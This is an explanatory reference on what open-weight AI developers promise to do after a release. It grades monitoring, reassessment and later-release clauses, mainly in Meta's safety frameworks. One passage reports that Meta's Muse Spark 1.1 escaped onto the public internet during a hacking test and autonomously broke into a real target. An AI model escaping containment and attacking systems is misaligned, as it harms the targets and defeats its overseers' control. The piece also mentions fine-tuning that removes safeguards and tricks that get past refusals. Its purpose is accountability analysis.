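# What open-weight AI developers promise to do after release: monitoring, reassessment and response clauses in safety frameworks

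## What is a post-release clause, and how can one judge it?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights, also called parameters, are numbers that the developer adjusts during training. There are often billions of them, and together they store what the model has learned. With a closed model such as GPT-6, OpenAI keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send in questions and get answers back. Meta, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA all publish the weights of some models, as well as documents on how they limit the dangers of what they build.

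A post-release clause is any sentence in a developer's documents about what it will do about a model after release. Developers can't undo the release, but they can still make promises about what they will do afterwards. Thinking Machines Lab, a smaller developer, calls release irreversible in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) and warns that bad actors can use public weights like anybody else. It had just published two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Some post-release clauses would commit a company to a specific act by a specific date, while others would let it do nothing for years without breaking its word.

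### What a developer loses when people download the weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can log every request, change the model overnight for all users, and close the account of anyone who abuses it. It can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded. The developer has no usage logs because questions and answers stay on the downloader's machine. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and the old file still works. There is also no account to close if someone abuses the model.

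A model's size offers less protection than it did when few people owned the hardware to run a very large one. Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, in October 2026, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it running at home on two Apple desktop machines.

Other companies keep some control over an open model after its release. Meta's announcement lists seven services that run Muse Spark Open for paying customers and four sites that offer the weights for download. The services can keep logs and close accounts, and a download site can take a file down if the developer asks. A developer that finds a serious problem in an open model can therefore warn the public, release a better version, ask hosts for help, or hold back its next model, but none of these steps affects copies that people have already downloaded.

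Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a mitigation (a measure meant to lower risk), but others can undo it through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. Fine-tuning can also add abilities. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because its weights would be public, but its announcement also directs developers to a fine-tuning tool. Because of this risk, Thinking Machines Lab ran a fine-tuning study on Inkling before release to find out how dangerous others could make it. A sensible estimate of residual risk, the risk that remains after mitigations, has to cover the changes others will make as well as the model the developer released.

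Outside developers download and modify open-weight models in large numbers. *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) reports that Google's open models, the Gemma family, had passed one billion downloads by 20 August 2026. A Chinese news report on the same announcement, IT之家's *谷歌开源端侧模型家族 Gemma 总下载量破 10 亿次，派生超 10 万个变体* (2026), says that developers had published more than 100,000 Gemma variants in two years. A modified copy of a released model, published or used by someone else, is called a derivative. No team could examine 100,000 derivatives by hand, so a company's promise to monitor them means little until it specifies which ones it will monitor.

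A model's risk can also change while its weights stay the same. Thinking Machines Lab argues that the danger of a release depends on outside conditions, such as how fast organisations patch their software, and that a model too risky to publish today may become safe enough later. By the same reasoning, a model can become riskier after release. If somebody builds a better tool for it to use or finds a new way of prompting it, the assessment from release day goes out of date.

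### Where the clauses appear

Most post-release clauses appear in one of two kinds of document. One is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies pledged to write such a policy. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had one by December 2025, including all five discussed here.

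In a typical framework, the company sets a threshold for a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model comes near the threshold, the company adds mitigations, and if those fall short, it stops the release or even the development. Nearly all of this happens before release, and much of it assumes that the company keeps the weights private. Eleven of the twelve policies in METR's survey, including those of all five developers here, include measures to prevent theft of the weights. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up that protection for that model.

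The survey also records which policies cover matters relevant after release. Nine of the twelve cover when and how often the company will test its models, which can include tests after deployment; NVIDIA's was one of the three that did not. All twelve provide for updating the policy itself. However, these counts show only whether a policy includes an element. A company that promises a fresh assessment every six months is counted the same as one that intends to reassess from time to time, and for an open-weight model that difference matters a good deal.

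The other common place to find a clause is the model card, a short document published with a model that states its uses, limits and test results. On Hugging Face, where many developers publish weights, the card is the model's front page. NVIDIA's page for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, for example, shows the licence at the top, with the card and the downloadable files on neighbouring tabs. Cards vary widely in what they cover. In its card for the small Aion Instruct model, Microsoft warns that the model can miss details and struggle with complex reasoning. Meta put the detailed safety results for Muse Spark Open in the model's card and announced that a full evaluation report would follow.

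Companies also make promises in blog posts, licences and longer reports. The document a promise appears in affects how long it lasts, because a framework covers every model that is capable enough, while a model card covers only one. A small open-weight model may never approach the capabilities a framework addresses, so its card may contain the only promises that apply to it.

### Watching, reassessment and later-release clauses

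Post-release clauses fall into three kinds according to the duty in them. The examples here are invented.

A watching clause is a promise to gather information about a released model's use, abuse or newly found abilities, for example, "We will search public download sites for copies of the model that no longer refuse dangerous requests."

A reassessment clause covers redoing a risk assessment after release. An example would be "We will repeat our hacking tests if outside researchers show that fine-tuning has made the model better at breaking into computers."

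A later-release clause lets what the developer learns change future releases or the framework itself, for example: "We will not publish the weights of a stronger model while our latest assessment of this one shows a severe risk."

The three depend on each other. Monitoring is of no use if the company never reassesses, and a company that promises to reassess on new evidence, but not to look for any, can wait indefinitely for someone else to bring it. The later-release clause is especially important for open weights, because the next model is the only one the developer still fully controls. Thinking Machines Lab proposes a version of this in its essay, which suggests widening access in steps and says to "let each release inform the next". The principle is sound, but it is weak as a promise because the essay does not state what the company would have to learn to hold a model back.

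A sentence that contains two duties, such as watching for misuse and reassessing if any is found, counts as both kinds of clause.

### The five developers and their open models

These are the current open-weight families as of early December 2026, with the newest releases in each.

- Meta: Muse Spark Open, released on 15 October 2026. It has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Meta publishes it under its own Muse Model License, which has limited commercial terms and lets many developers use the model for free.
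- OpenAI: gpt-oss, which dates from 5 August 2025, as Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025) records. The other four developers have all released open-weight models within the past two months, but gpt-oss is still in use. OpenAI itself ran the 120-billion-parameter version in August 2026 to measure the speed of a new chip, in OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*. The releases that OpenAI listed between 22 September and 4 November 2026 were GPT-6 models and an image generator, and it announced none of them as open-weight.
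- Google: Gemma, now in its fourth generation according to Google DeepMind's *Google Gemma Open Models*, the official documentation. Google added a 12-billion-parameter version on 3 June 2026, which Lacombe and Martins (2026), in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*, present as a model for laptops. The newest member is CellGemma, a Gemma 4 model that predicts how cells respond to drugs; Razzaq (2026), in *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*, reported it at the start of December.
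- Microsoft: Aion Instruct, a model of 2.3 billion parameters that Microsoft released on 19 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model*, reports that it carries the MIT licence, a very permissive one, and that it takes over from Phi-4-mini inside Microsoft's Edge browser.
- NVIDIA: Nemotron, now at version 3.5. Briski (2026), in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*, introduced Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and Bolt in October, and NVIDIA announced Nemotron 3.5 Decision on 1 December. Nemotron 4 is due in early 2027. The company also publishes open models for robots, self-driving vehicles and biology.

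Dobler (2026) reports in *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen* that Microsoft also plans to license the weights of its MAI models to business customers. Customers can adapt the models but may run them only in Azure, Microsoft's own cloud. This may sound like an open-weight release, but it isn't one, because the customer's copy stays on Microsoft's machines.

Muse Spark Open has about 350 times as many parameters as Aion Instruct, so their developers shouldn't be expected to make the same post-release commitments. A clause that would be inadequate for a model that can carry out long software tasks by itself may be enough for one that summarises web pages. The grades below measure only how definite a promise is, so readers have to judge separately how much harm a model could do.

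### The grading scheme

The scheme used here to judge every clause was developed for this reference. No developer or lawmaker has adopted it, and outside reviewers grade safety frameworks by their own methods. The scheme starts with a question about reach, then covers six points.

Reach comes first because most of these companies run products as well as publishing weights, and a clause can cover the products alone. Microsoft's recent change of models shows how much turns on this. Edge users got Aion Instruct in place of Phi-4-mini because Microsoft made the switch. Windows is to follow, and Al-Joundi (2026), in *Microsoft Aion Instruct*, tells app developers that for most of them the change "will happen behind the scenes". A person who had downloaded the weights of Phi-4-mini still has Phi-4-mini. So if a company promises to "update deployed models when we find a flaw", it may keep its word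 perfectly in its own browser and do nothing at all for the file on that person's disk. (Owning the product does not guarantee information, either. As Faisal notes, Aion Instruct runs on the user's device in Edge and the text never leaves it.)

A clause covers downloaded copies if it gives the developer a duty concerning them. A duty to search for dangerous derivatives, test them or warn people about them is enough, even if the developer cannot control the copies. The possible labels are "downloaded copies", "own products only" and "unclear". A clause labelled "own products only" keeps its points, but they are not evidence of what the company will do for an open-weight model.

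Then the clause gets one point for each of six things that the developer has named in it.

| Point | Enough to earn it | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A team, an officer or an outside body | "We" or "the company" |
| What is watched | A source or kind of evidence, such as derivatives on a particular site | "Risks", "the ecosystem" |
| Trigger | An event, finding or date that obliges the developer to act | "As needed", "where appropriate" |
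| Action | A step that an outsider would recognise, such as repeating a particular test | "Appropriate measures" |
| Deadline | A date or a number of days | "Promptly", "regularly" |
| Public record | A document that anyone can open | An internal report, "sharing what we learn" |

Each clause earns whole points only. A clause gets no point for saying "we", because almost every sentence in a company's own policy does, so the point would not help distinguish clauses. In reassessment and later-release clauses, "what is watched" means the evidence that the developer will weigh. A recurring date, such as "every six months", gets the points for both trigger and deadline, because it starts the duty and shows when the company is late. Another sentence in the same document counts if it plainly completes the clause, because drafters often put the responsible team or the reporting duty in a separate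 paragraph.

The scheme is crude in that it scores only how clear a promise is, so a promise of little value can get full marks. For example, a company could score six out of six by promising that its press office will count the model's downloads every Friday and post the number by Monday.

### "Will", "may" and "aim to"

A clause earns no point for its verb, but the verb determines whether the clause makes a promise that can be graded. "Will" commits the company to something it could fail to do. "May" only reserves a freedom the company already had, so nothing it does or fails to do can contradict the clause. "Aim to" lies in between, because it promises an effort. The company breaks that promise only by not trying, which outsiders can rarely check. The verb should therefore appear next to the score whenever it is weaker than "will".

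The wording of real policies ranges from optional to mandatory. METR's survey quotes xAI, the developer of the Grok models, introducing the procedures in its framework as ones that it "may utilize", which makes them much weaker as commitments. The survey also quotes California's law on frontier AI, which uses "shall", the usual word for a legal duty.

A clause can use a firm verb without specifying the action. According to the same survey, Amazon's framework provides that once tests show a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards". Amazon wrote this about its most capable models in general, not about released weights, but it is still a fair test of the scheme. The company specifies who acts, what evidence counts and what triggers the duty. It doesn't commit to a particular safeguard, so almost any response would satisfy the clause, and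 it doesn't commit to a date or to telling anyone. The clause therefore meets three of the six points and uses "will".

Conditions can also leave a "will" with little force. In "we will reassess the model if we determine that its risk has materially changed", the company decides whether the duty ever begins. The clause earns the point for having a trigger, since a finding counts as one, but in practice it is close to a "may".

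### Why a specific promise can be uncheckable

Suppose a company writes, "Our cyber team will repeat its intrusion tests within 30 days of any internal finding that fine-tuning has improved the model's hacking." This clause specifies five points: a team, a kind of evidence, a trigger, an action and a deadline. The promise is precise, but only the company's staff could know if it had been broken, because outsiders would see nothing whether the team made such a finding and skipped the tests or made no finding at all.

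To catch a breach, an outsider needs to know that the duty has begun, when it is due, and where the result should appear. The scheme covers these with a trigger that is visible from outside, a deadline and a public record. Without a deadline, the company can always say that the work is still under way. The total score alone therefore does not show whether a promise can be checked, and two clauses with equal scores can differ a great deal in practice.

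Such a clause is often easy to repair. The company in the example could add that it will publish a note every six months, giving either the test results or a statement that no such finding occurred. Requiring a statement even when there was no finding matters most, because the company would then break its promise by publishing nothing. The company could still lie, but a false public statement is more serious than neglecting to run a test.

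### Two invented clauses, scored

A typical vague clause might read, "We aim to monitor our released models and may take appropriate action as new risks emerge."

An example of a strong post-release clause is "Every 90 days after release, the Model Safety Team will test the ten most downloaded derivatives on Hugging Face for help with cyberattacks, and will publish the results in the model card within 14 days."

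The vague clause leaves its reach unclear. "Our released models" might mean the weights that people have downloaded or the same model inside the company's own chatbot, and the company could later choose whichever reading suited it. The strong clause reaches downloaded copies, since it requires the team to test derivatives on a public site.

| Point | Vague clause | Strong clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | 0: only "we" | 1: the Model Safety Team |
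| What is watched | 0: "released models", with no kind of evidence | 1: the ten most downloaded derivatives on Hugging Face |
| Trigger | 0: "as new risks emerge" | 1: every 90 days after release |
| Action | 0: "appropriate action" | 1: a test for help with cyberattacks |
| Deadline | 0: none | 1: 14 days |
| Public record | 0: none | 1: results in the model card |
| Total | 0 of 6, "aim to" and "may" | 6 of 6, "will" |

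The second row is the hardest to score for the vague clause. The clause doesn't say what evidence the company will collect, whether from download sites, news of attacks or its own tests. A generous grader might still give a point for "released models", since the phrase mentions what the company will look at, but every watching clause is about released models. The clause fails more clearly on the trigger, because a risk's emergence can't be dated, so nobody can tell which day the company had to act.

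Suppose both companies publish a model on the same day, and five weeks later someone uploads a derivative that writes working malware and becomes popular. The company with the vague clause can keep its promise even if it does nothing. The company with the strong clause must begin its test by day 90 and publish the results by day 104. If the model card has no results on day 105, anyone can see that the company has broken its promise.

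The strong clause still has gaps. It doesn't cover derivatives that people keep private or share on other sites, or a dangerous derivative that ranks eleventh in downloads. More seriously, the company promises to test and publish, but not to act on a bad result. It could report that eight of the ten derivatives help with cyberattacks, release a stronger model the following week, and keep its full score. Only a later-release clause, scored separately, would close that last gap.

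## What does Meta promise to do after it releases a model?

Meta's safety framework has had three names in under two years. Meta published version 1.1 in February 2025 as the *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta, 2025) and version 2 in April 2026 as the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. By October 2026, when it released Muse Spark Open, Meta was evaluating models under the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

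That newest text now governs Meta's releases. Meta describes it in a single sentence of its October announcement, saying that the framework covers the most severe risks and that Muse Spark Open met its thresholds for release. Those thresholds determine whether Meta may release a model, but they don't cover what Meta will do afterwards. The clauses graded below come from the two earlier texts, mostly from version 2, and Meta may have strengthened, softened or dropped any of them since April. Anyone who wants to hold Meta to one of these clauses would first need to compare it with the newest framework, which the announcement links to through a post on developing capable models responsibly.

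In the April text, Meta makes two fairly definite promises about what it will do after release. It will update a model's public risk report when circumstances change, and it will update the framework at least once a year. Its promises to monitor released models are much weaker, and none commits Meta to look for dangerous copies of a model whose weights it has published.

### The February 2025 text

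Version 1.1 included little about the period after release, and nearly all of it was in a closing section on future work. Meta wrote that keeping the framework current required it to monitor models "in their deployed context" and follow changes in the wider AI field, and that it would revise the framework based on what it learned. It added that it "may choose to reevaluate certain models" under a revised framework. It also listed better methods for "post-release monitoring of open source AI models" among the topics it would continue to research.

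Of these three statements, only the promise to update the framework scores at all. It earns one point of six, because an outsider could recognise the action, but Meta did not say who would do it, when, or what would trigger it, and did not commit to publishing the result. The sentence on re-evaluation uses "may", so Meta could have kept its word without ever retesting a released model. The research item is the most interesting of the three because it was the only one specifically about open models, and Meta listed it as future work. In early 2025 the company was releasing weights while it regarded the methods for monitoring them as unfinished.

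### What Meta changed in April 2026

*Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta's announcement of version 2, called that version "significantly updated and more rigorous". The main wording changes that matter after a release are as follows.

| Subject | Version 1.1, February 2025 | Version 2, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model at the "critical" threshold | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
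| Model at the "high" threshold | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| What makes a model "high" | "Significant uplift" towards a threat scenario | Could "substantially contribute" to one |
| Who approves a release | "A leadership team" | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Updates to a model's risk report | No clause | "Promptly", after a material change |
| Updates to the framework | No date | At least every twelve months |
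| Research on monitoring | "Post-release monitoring of open source AI models" | "Post-deployment monitoring of models" |
| Re-evaluating released models | "May choose to" | "May choose to" |

The change at the "high" threshold is a smaller retreat than the labels suggest. Version 1.1 barred Meta from releasing a "high" model but also required it to add mitigations until the risk was moderate, at which point it could have released the model. In version 2, Meta also made the "high" rating easier to reach. A model now gets it if it could be a material factor in a threat scenario, which is Meta's term for a worked-out path to a catastrophe. More models should therefore get the rating, and fewer of them should be withheld because of it.

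Meta has already used the new rule. In its July 2026 evaluation report on Muse Spark 1.1, Meta (2026) rated the model "high" before mitigations, though not for loss of control. It then judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower" in every domain, and released the model.

For open weights, much now depends on whether mitigations last, and version 2 deals with this mainly before release. When Meta considers publishing weights, it promises to train the model further in the dangerous fields to find out how capable others could make it, and to test its safeguards on the assumption that attackers can do the same. Meta also writes that a model which reaches one of its operational thresholds would need mitigations "throughout the model lifecycle". It can ensure this on its own servers but not on other people's computers, and version 2 has no separate plan for what to do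 if people defeat an open model's safeguards after release. Meta would have to do little more than update its report on the model.

Version 2 also partly fixes a problem that open releases create. Meta's framework covers only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that people could not already bring about. Version 1.1 made the comparison with all "existing tools and resources", so every powerful model that anyone published would become one of those tools and make the next model look less dangerous. Version 2 makes the comparison with what people could do "without access to general-purpose AI", so earlier releases no longer have this effect. However, both versions let the comparison group in uplift studies, which are experiments on how much a model helps people with a task, use existing AI models.

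In version 2, Meta removed the words "open source" from the research item. This may just be tidying, because version 2 defines deployment broadly enough to include publishing weights. But the old wording drew attention to the harder problem of monitoring downloaded copies. Meta also removed version 1.1's sentence about its intention to keep releasing models openly.

### When Meta will update its report on a model

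The most useful clause for an open-weight model concerns the preparedness report, Meta's longer report on a model's severe risks, its mitigations and the reasons for releasing it. Meta promises to publish one for each closed or open release that counts as "Frontier AI", and to update it "promptly" after any change in circumstances that "materially alters our previous risk assessment". Its two examples are the model's involvement in "a major incident" and a deployment that lets people do more with the model than before, such as a move from closed deployment to open release. Muse Spark made that move in October.

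This is a reassessment clause with "will", and it scores four points. It has a named officer, because elsewhere in version 2 Meta makes the Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for preparedness reports. The two examples give it a trigger, the update is a recognisable action, and the report is public. "Promptly" doesn't count as a deadline, and the clause gets no point for evidence because Meta doesn't commit to considering anything in particular, such as new tests or outsiders' findings. The clause covers downloaded copies, since the reports cover open releases and a model can be involved in an incident on anyone's machine.

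How much the clause requires depends on the word "major", which Meta does not define. An event in August 2026 shows the difficulty. Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had got onto the public internet during a test of its hacking ability. The model had carried out an attack on its own and broken into a real target. Two days after the disclosure, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, calling the incident serious and questioning Meta's containment of the model, its detection of anomalies and its rules for loosening safeguards during tests.

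Most people would call that a major incident, but Meta could argue that the failure lay in the test environment, that it had already rated the model "high", and that nothing had materially altered its assessment. The wording supports either view. The dispute would at least be public, because Meta announced the incident and anyone can check for a new version of the report. If a downloaded copy of an open model did the same thing in a private network, there might be no announcement.

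Under Version 2, Meta also presumes that a modified model has the same risk rating as the original, and needs at least equivalent mitigations, if the change is not "material". This works for Meta's own small updates but makes little sense for derivatives built by others, which are often made to remove the mitigations. Meta sets no rule for those derivatives.

### What Meta will watch

Meta's monitoring clauses are brief. The broadest is one sentence on incident response. Meta writes that it maintains a "comprehensive global incident response program", which identifies incidents from internal and external sources and reports critical ones "as appropriate". The clause scores one point because incidents are at least a kind of evidence. Meta doesn't say who runs the programme, what makes an incident critical, who would receive a report or how soon. News of an attack with a downloaded model could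 count as an external source, but the clause doesn't require Meta to look for such news, so it is unclear how far it covers downloaded models.

On cybersecurity, Meta promises to monitor for malicious use and for breaches of its mitigations "across our products". Because of that phrase, the clause is labelled "own products only". It doesn't require Meta to ask the outside services that run Muse Spark Open for their logs. The clause scores two points, for the evidence and for the officer in charge.

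In version 2, the Director of Alignment and Risk "bears responsibility" for carrying out the whole lifecycle of risk assessment and mitigation. That plainly includes monitoring the mitigations, so the Director is responsible under several clauses in which Meta otherwise writes only "we". The Director's responsibility doesn't clearly extend to the incident response programme, so that clause has no named person responsible for it.

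For chemical and biological risks, Meta promises to keep monitoring "the efficacy of our mitigations" after deployment. This clause gets one point, for the officer. Deployment doesn't count as a trigger, because every post-release clause starts there. Meta doesn't say how it will measure efficacy, which is odd, because the same section includes a measure, BioTIER, which is a set of requests for information that could help someone build a biological weapon. As an example of its standard for riskier models, Meta requires a model to refuse or safely answer at least 80 per cent of these requests, and at least 40 per cent when testers use known tricks to get past the safeguards.

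So a model could meet the example standard while up to 60 per cent of its answers under attack were neither refusals nor safe. New attacks appear all the time. If Meta promised to rerun BioTIER every few months with the latest attacks and publish the scores, its monitoring commitment would be specific. It could do this as easily for an open model as for a closed one, because it has the weights of both. As written, the clause would allow almost any activity to count as monitoring. It is also unclear whether the clause covers open-weight releases. Meta's definition of deployment includes publishing weights, but Meta adds that not every requirement applies to every type of deployment, and does not say whether the monitoring requirement applies to published weights.

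### How the next release could change

The clause on revising the framework itself has the highest score in version 2, with five points, and it uses the verb "will". Meta will update the text when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or Meta's adherence to it, "has been materially undermined", and in any case at least every twelve months. The Director of Alignment and Risk and the Chief AI Officer must confirm the new version, which Meta will publish with a justification for each change.

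The clause stays at five because it doesn't earn the sixth point, for evidence, though a more generous grader would give it full marks. Meta will base the update on models "in their deployed context" and on the ecosystem, the same vague phrase as in 2025. In another section, Meta lists user feedback, serious incidents and near misses among the things that inform its search for new risks, but it doesn't tie that list to the yearly update.

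This is also the only clause that an outsider can check from start to finish. Version 2 carries the date 7 April 2026, so an update was due by 7 April 2027 at the latest. Version 1.1 had stood for fourteen months, which would have broken the new rule. If the Superintelligence Scaling Framework is the successor to version 2, Meta replaced the text about six months before it had to. (The introduction to version 2 has a looser form of the same promise, to review the text every year and update it "as appropriate". A lawyer for Meta would presumably prefer that one.)

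However, a new edition need not be stricter. Meta could learn that people were misusing an open model, rewrite the framework on time, and loosen it. The clause would still do some good, since Meta would have to explain the change publicly.

The clause on residual risk comes closest to linking one release with the next. Before each deployment, Meta analyses that risk, and the analysis "incorporates information about evaluations and reported incidents from other relevant models". If somebody used one Muse model in an attack, Meta should take that into account before it releases another. The clause gets four points: an officer makes the decision, incidents and evaluations are the evidence, a planned deployment is the trigger, and the preparedness report must give the grounds for the final rating. It sets no date or number of days, but the analysis must come before deployment.

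Meta decides which models are "relevant" under this commitment, so an outsider who finds no mention of an incident in a report can't tell whether Meta considered it. Meta also only has to incorporate the information, and no finding about a released model, however bad, obliges it to delay the next one. The wording is also a little weaker than "will" because Meta uses the present tense to describe what it does.

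| Clause in version 2 | Kind | Reach | Verb | Points earned | Score | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update the preparedness report after a material change | Reassessment | Downloaded copies | "Will" | Who, trigger, action, public record | 4 | No clause |
| Re-evaluate certain models under a revised framework | Reassessment | Unclear | "May" | Who | 1 | 0 |
| Run an incident response programme | Watching | Unclear | "Maintain" | What is watched | 1 | No clause |
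| Monitor malicious cyber use | Watching | Own products only | "Will" | Who, what is watched | 2 | No clause |
| Monitor chemical and biological mitigations | Watching | Unclear | "Will" | Who | 1 | No clause |
| Research better monitoring methods | Watching | Unclear | "Will" | None | 0 | 0 |
| Update the framework | Later-release | Unclear | "Will" | Who, trigger, action, deadline, public record | 5 | 1 |
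| Use other models' incidents in residual risk analysis | Later-release | Unclear | Present tense | Who, what is watched, trigger, public record | 4 | No clause |

Employees might notice breaches that outsiders can't see. In version 2 of the framework, Meta writes that it is developing a protocol for staff to report non-compliance, anonymously if they wish and with protection against retaliation. The reports would go to the Director of Alignment and Risk, the Chief AI Officer and an internal governance team. The first two are also responsible for keeping most of these promises, so they would often receive reports about their own conduct.

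### Which open models the framework covers

These duties apply only to models that count as "Frontier AI", and the definition of that term has changed a good deal. In version 1.1, the glossary limited it to models that "exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", but the introduction used "match or exceed". Under either wording, a company could keep releasing open models without the framework ever applying, as long as they trailed the best closed ones.

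In version 2, Meta replaced this with two tests, of which a model needs to meet only one. A model meets the capability test if it is "reasonably likely" to be more capable, in any of the catastrophic risk areas, than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models. It also meets that test if it is reasonably likely to equal or surpass a model that Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a catastrophe without mitigations. A model meets the compute test if Meta trained it with at least 10^26 operations.

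Muse Glimmer, a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, almost certainly does not meet the compute test. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reported its release on 10 August 2026. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text). At that rate, Glimmer would reach 10^26 operations only after about 550 trillion tokens, and developers who publish their token counts have mostly reported tens of trillions. Even Muse Spark Open, with 42 billion parameters active at a time, would need roughly 400 trillion. (Reinforcement learning also counts towards the total and is harder to estimate.) For most open models, the outcome will therefore depend on the capability test.

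A month earlier, Meta had rated Muse Spark 1.1 "high" before mitigations, so any later model likely to match it would be Frontier AI. With 30 billion parameters, Glimmer probably doesn't match Muse Spark 1.1 or surpass the most advanced models, which would put it outside the framework. Size is only a rough guide to capability, though, and Meta decides based on what it expects the model to be able to do. The phrase "our existing models" is also ambiguous, because Meta doesn't specify whether a model must beat all of its predecessors or only some. Glimmer could easily beat Meta's older open models while trailing Muse Spark.

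If Glimmer is not covered, the framework does not require Meta to publish a preparedness report on it, so there is no report to update after an incident. This is defensible, because a company has limited staff for safety work and it makes sense to spend their time on the models that could do the most harm. The point of comparison is also fixed, so a future Glimmer that matched Muse Spark 1.1 would be covered even if much stronger models existed by then. Version 1.1 of the framework would not have covered it in that situation.

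A small open model already in circulation can still come to pose the kind of risk the framework is meant to address without ever being covered by it. Meta defines Frontier AI as a model that "we are developing for deployment", and it applies the tests when it builds the model. If outsiders fine-tuned Glimmer until it was as good at hacking as Muse Spark 1.1, the definition would not cover the new version, because Meta would not have developed it.

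### What the licences add

A licence is the only document that binds the people who download a model. Meta's Llama 4 Community License, from 2025, lets the company end the agreement with anyone who breaks its terms. That person must then delete the model and stop using it. The terms forbid uses such as weapons development and malicious code, and Meta provides addresses where people can report violations.

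This clause clearly applies to downloaded copies, which most of the framework does not. It still earns only one point, for the action, and the word "may" leaves Meta free to overlook any breach. Meta also has to learn of a breach before it can act, and a criminal is unlikely to delete the file because Meta's lawyers demand it. The clause is more useful against companies, which are easier to identify and have something to lose. It depends on the user's behaviour, not on the model's risk. If Llama 4 turned out to be far more dangerous than Meta had thought, Meta could not use the clause to recall it from users who had not breached the terms.

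Muse Spark Open is released under the Muse Model License, so the Llama terms don't bind the people who download it. In its October announcement, Meta mentions only the new licence's commercial terms, which determine who has to pay and give Meta no way to respond to a newly found danger.

### Can outsiders do the watching instead?

Meta argues that its own monitoring clauses matter less for open models because outsiders can monitor them too. Outside researchers can study a closed model only through the company's service and under its rules. With the weights, they can look inside the model, fine-tune it, remove its refusals and publish what they find without permission. Many more people test the model than Meta could employ, and the company can use their results to assess the next one. Meta made this case in 2025, when it predicted that community testing would improve both the safety of its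 own models and the science of risk evaluation. In version 2, Meta kept only the prediction about risk evaluation.

The central question about an open release is whether fine-tuning makes the model dangerous. Outsiders can investigate this properly only if they have the weights or a company lets them fine-tune its model. Their findings are also public from the start, whereas Meta chooses what goes into its own reports.

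Critics of open release answer that community testing comes too late to help much with the model being tested, though it is valuable for the next one. If a researcher discovers in the third week that a cheap modification makes the model good at hacking, everyone who downloaded it in the first two weeks still has it, and now they also know about the modification. Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes open weights itself, concedes that release is irreversible.

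Even for the next model, the argument depends on somebody at Meta collecting outside findings and acting on them, which Meta hasn't promised in writing. In version 2, Meta promises to identify incidents and to take reported incidents into account, but a paper showing that fine-tuning defeats a safeguard is not an incident. It might be a change that "materially alters" the risk assessment, which would require Meta to update its report, but Meta alone decides whether it is. Meta also sets no deadline for answering outside researchers and doesn't have to publish what it concludes from their work, so it could ignore their findings without breaking a promise.

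Zuckerberg makes a broader form of the argument in his essay *The Future is for Everyone*, which proposes a "balance of power as the foundation of safety". ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) covered the essay on 10 August, the day of Glimmer's release. He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, is more dangerous if a few institutions control it than if everyone has it. If he is right, releasing a model partly offsets the risk it creates, because defenders get it at the same time as attackers. That may hold for software, where defenders can use a model to find and fix flaws first. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because making and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than getting an answer from a chatbot. In either case, the argument supports releasing models but leaves open what Meta will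 do if one causes harm.

The essay makes one offer that might bear on this. According to the commentator Daly, it offers regulators an independent board, alongside promises to investors, politicians and users. Daly is scornful of all these promises, writing that they "cost nothing today", while Meta immediately gets permits, tax treatment and goodwill. For open weights, the board's value would depend on whether it could order a fresh assessment of a released model, or hold back the next model until Meta had finished that assessment. If it could only give advice, Meta would remain the sole judge of what counts as major, material or relevant.

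## Did Meta follow its own clauses when it released Muse Spark's weights?

The release of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026 tests Meta's promise to update a preparedness report "promptly" when a model moves from closed deployment to open release.

The evidence doesn't yet show whether Meta kept the promise. On release day Meta had published a model card but no full evaluation report, and it is unclear whether the report had appeared by 5 December. By October Meta had also moved to a newer framework, which may or may not contain the clause.

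### From closed to open in six months

Muse Spark was at first the closed model behind Meta AI, the company's assistant. Meta announced the model's preparedness report on 8 April 2026, in the same post as version 2 of the framework. The full report, *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, is dated 28 April. Meta judged that without mitigations the model probably reached "high" for chemical and biological risks, because it could not rule out that the model would materially help someone carry out a threat scenario. After adding safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and approved the model for release in Meta AI.

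Meta published further reports when it changed how people could use the model. *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* covers a mode that reasons for longer and coordinates several agents, and it includes only the tests that mattered most for that mode. Meta followed it on 9 July with a report on Muse Spark 1.1, which it offered to outside developers through an API that lets their software send requests to the model on Meta's servers. Meta centred that assessment on the API because the API gave users more freedom than any other Meta product.

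| | Muse Spark, April | Muse Spark 1.1, July |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological risk before mitigations | "High" | "High" |
| Cybersecurity risk before mitigations | "Moderate or lower" | "High" not ruled out |
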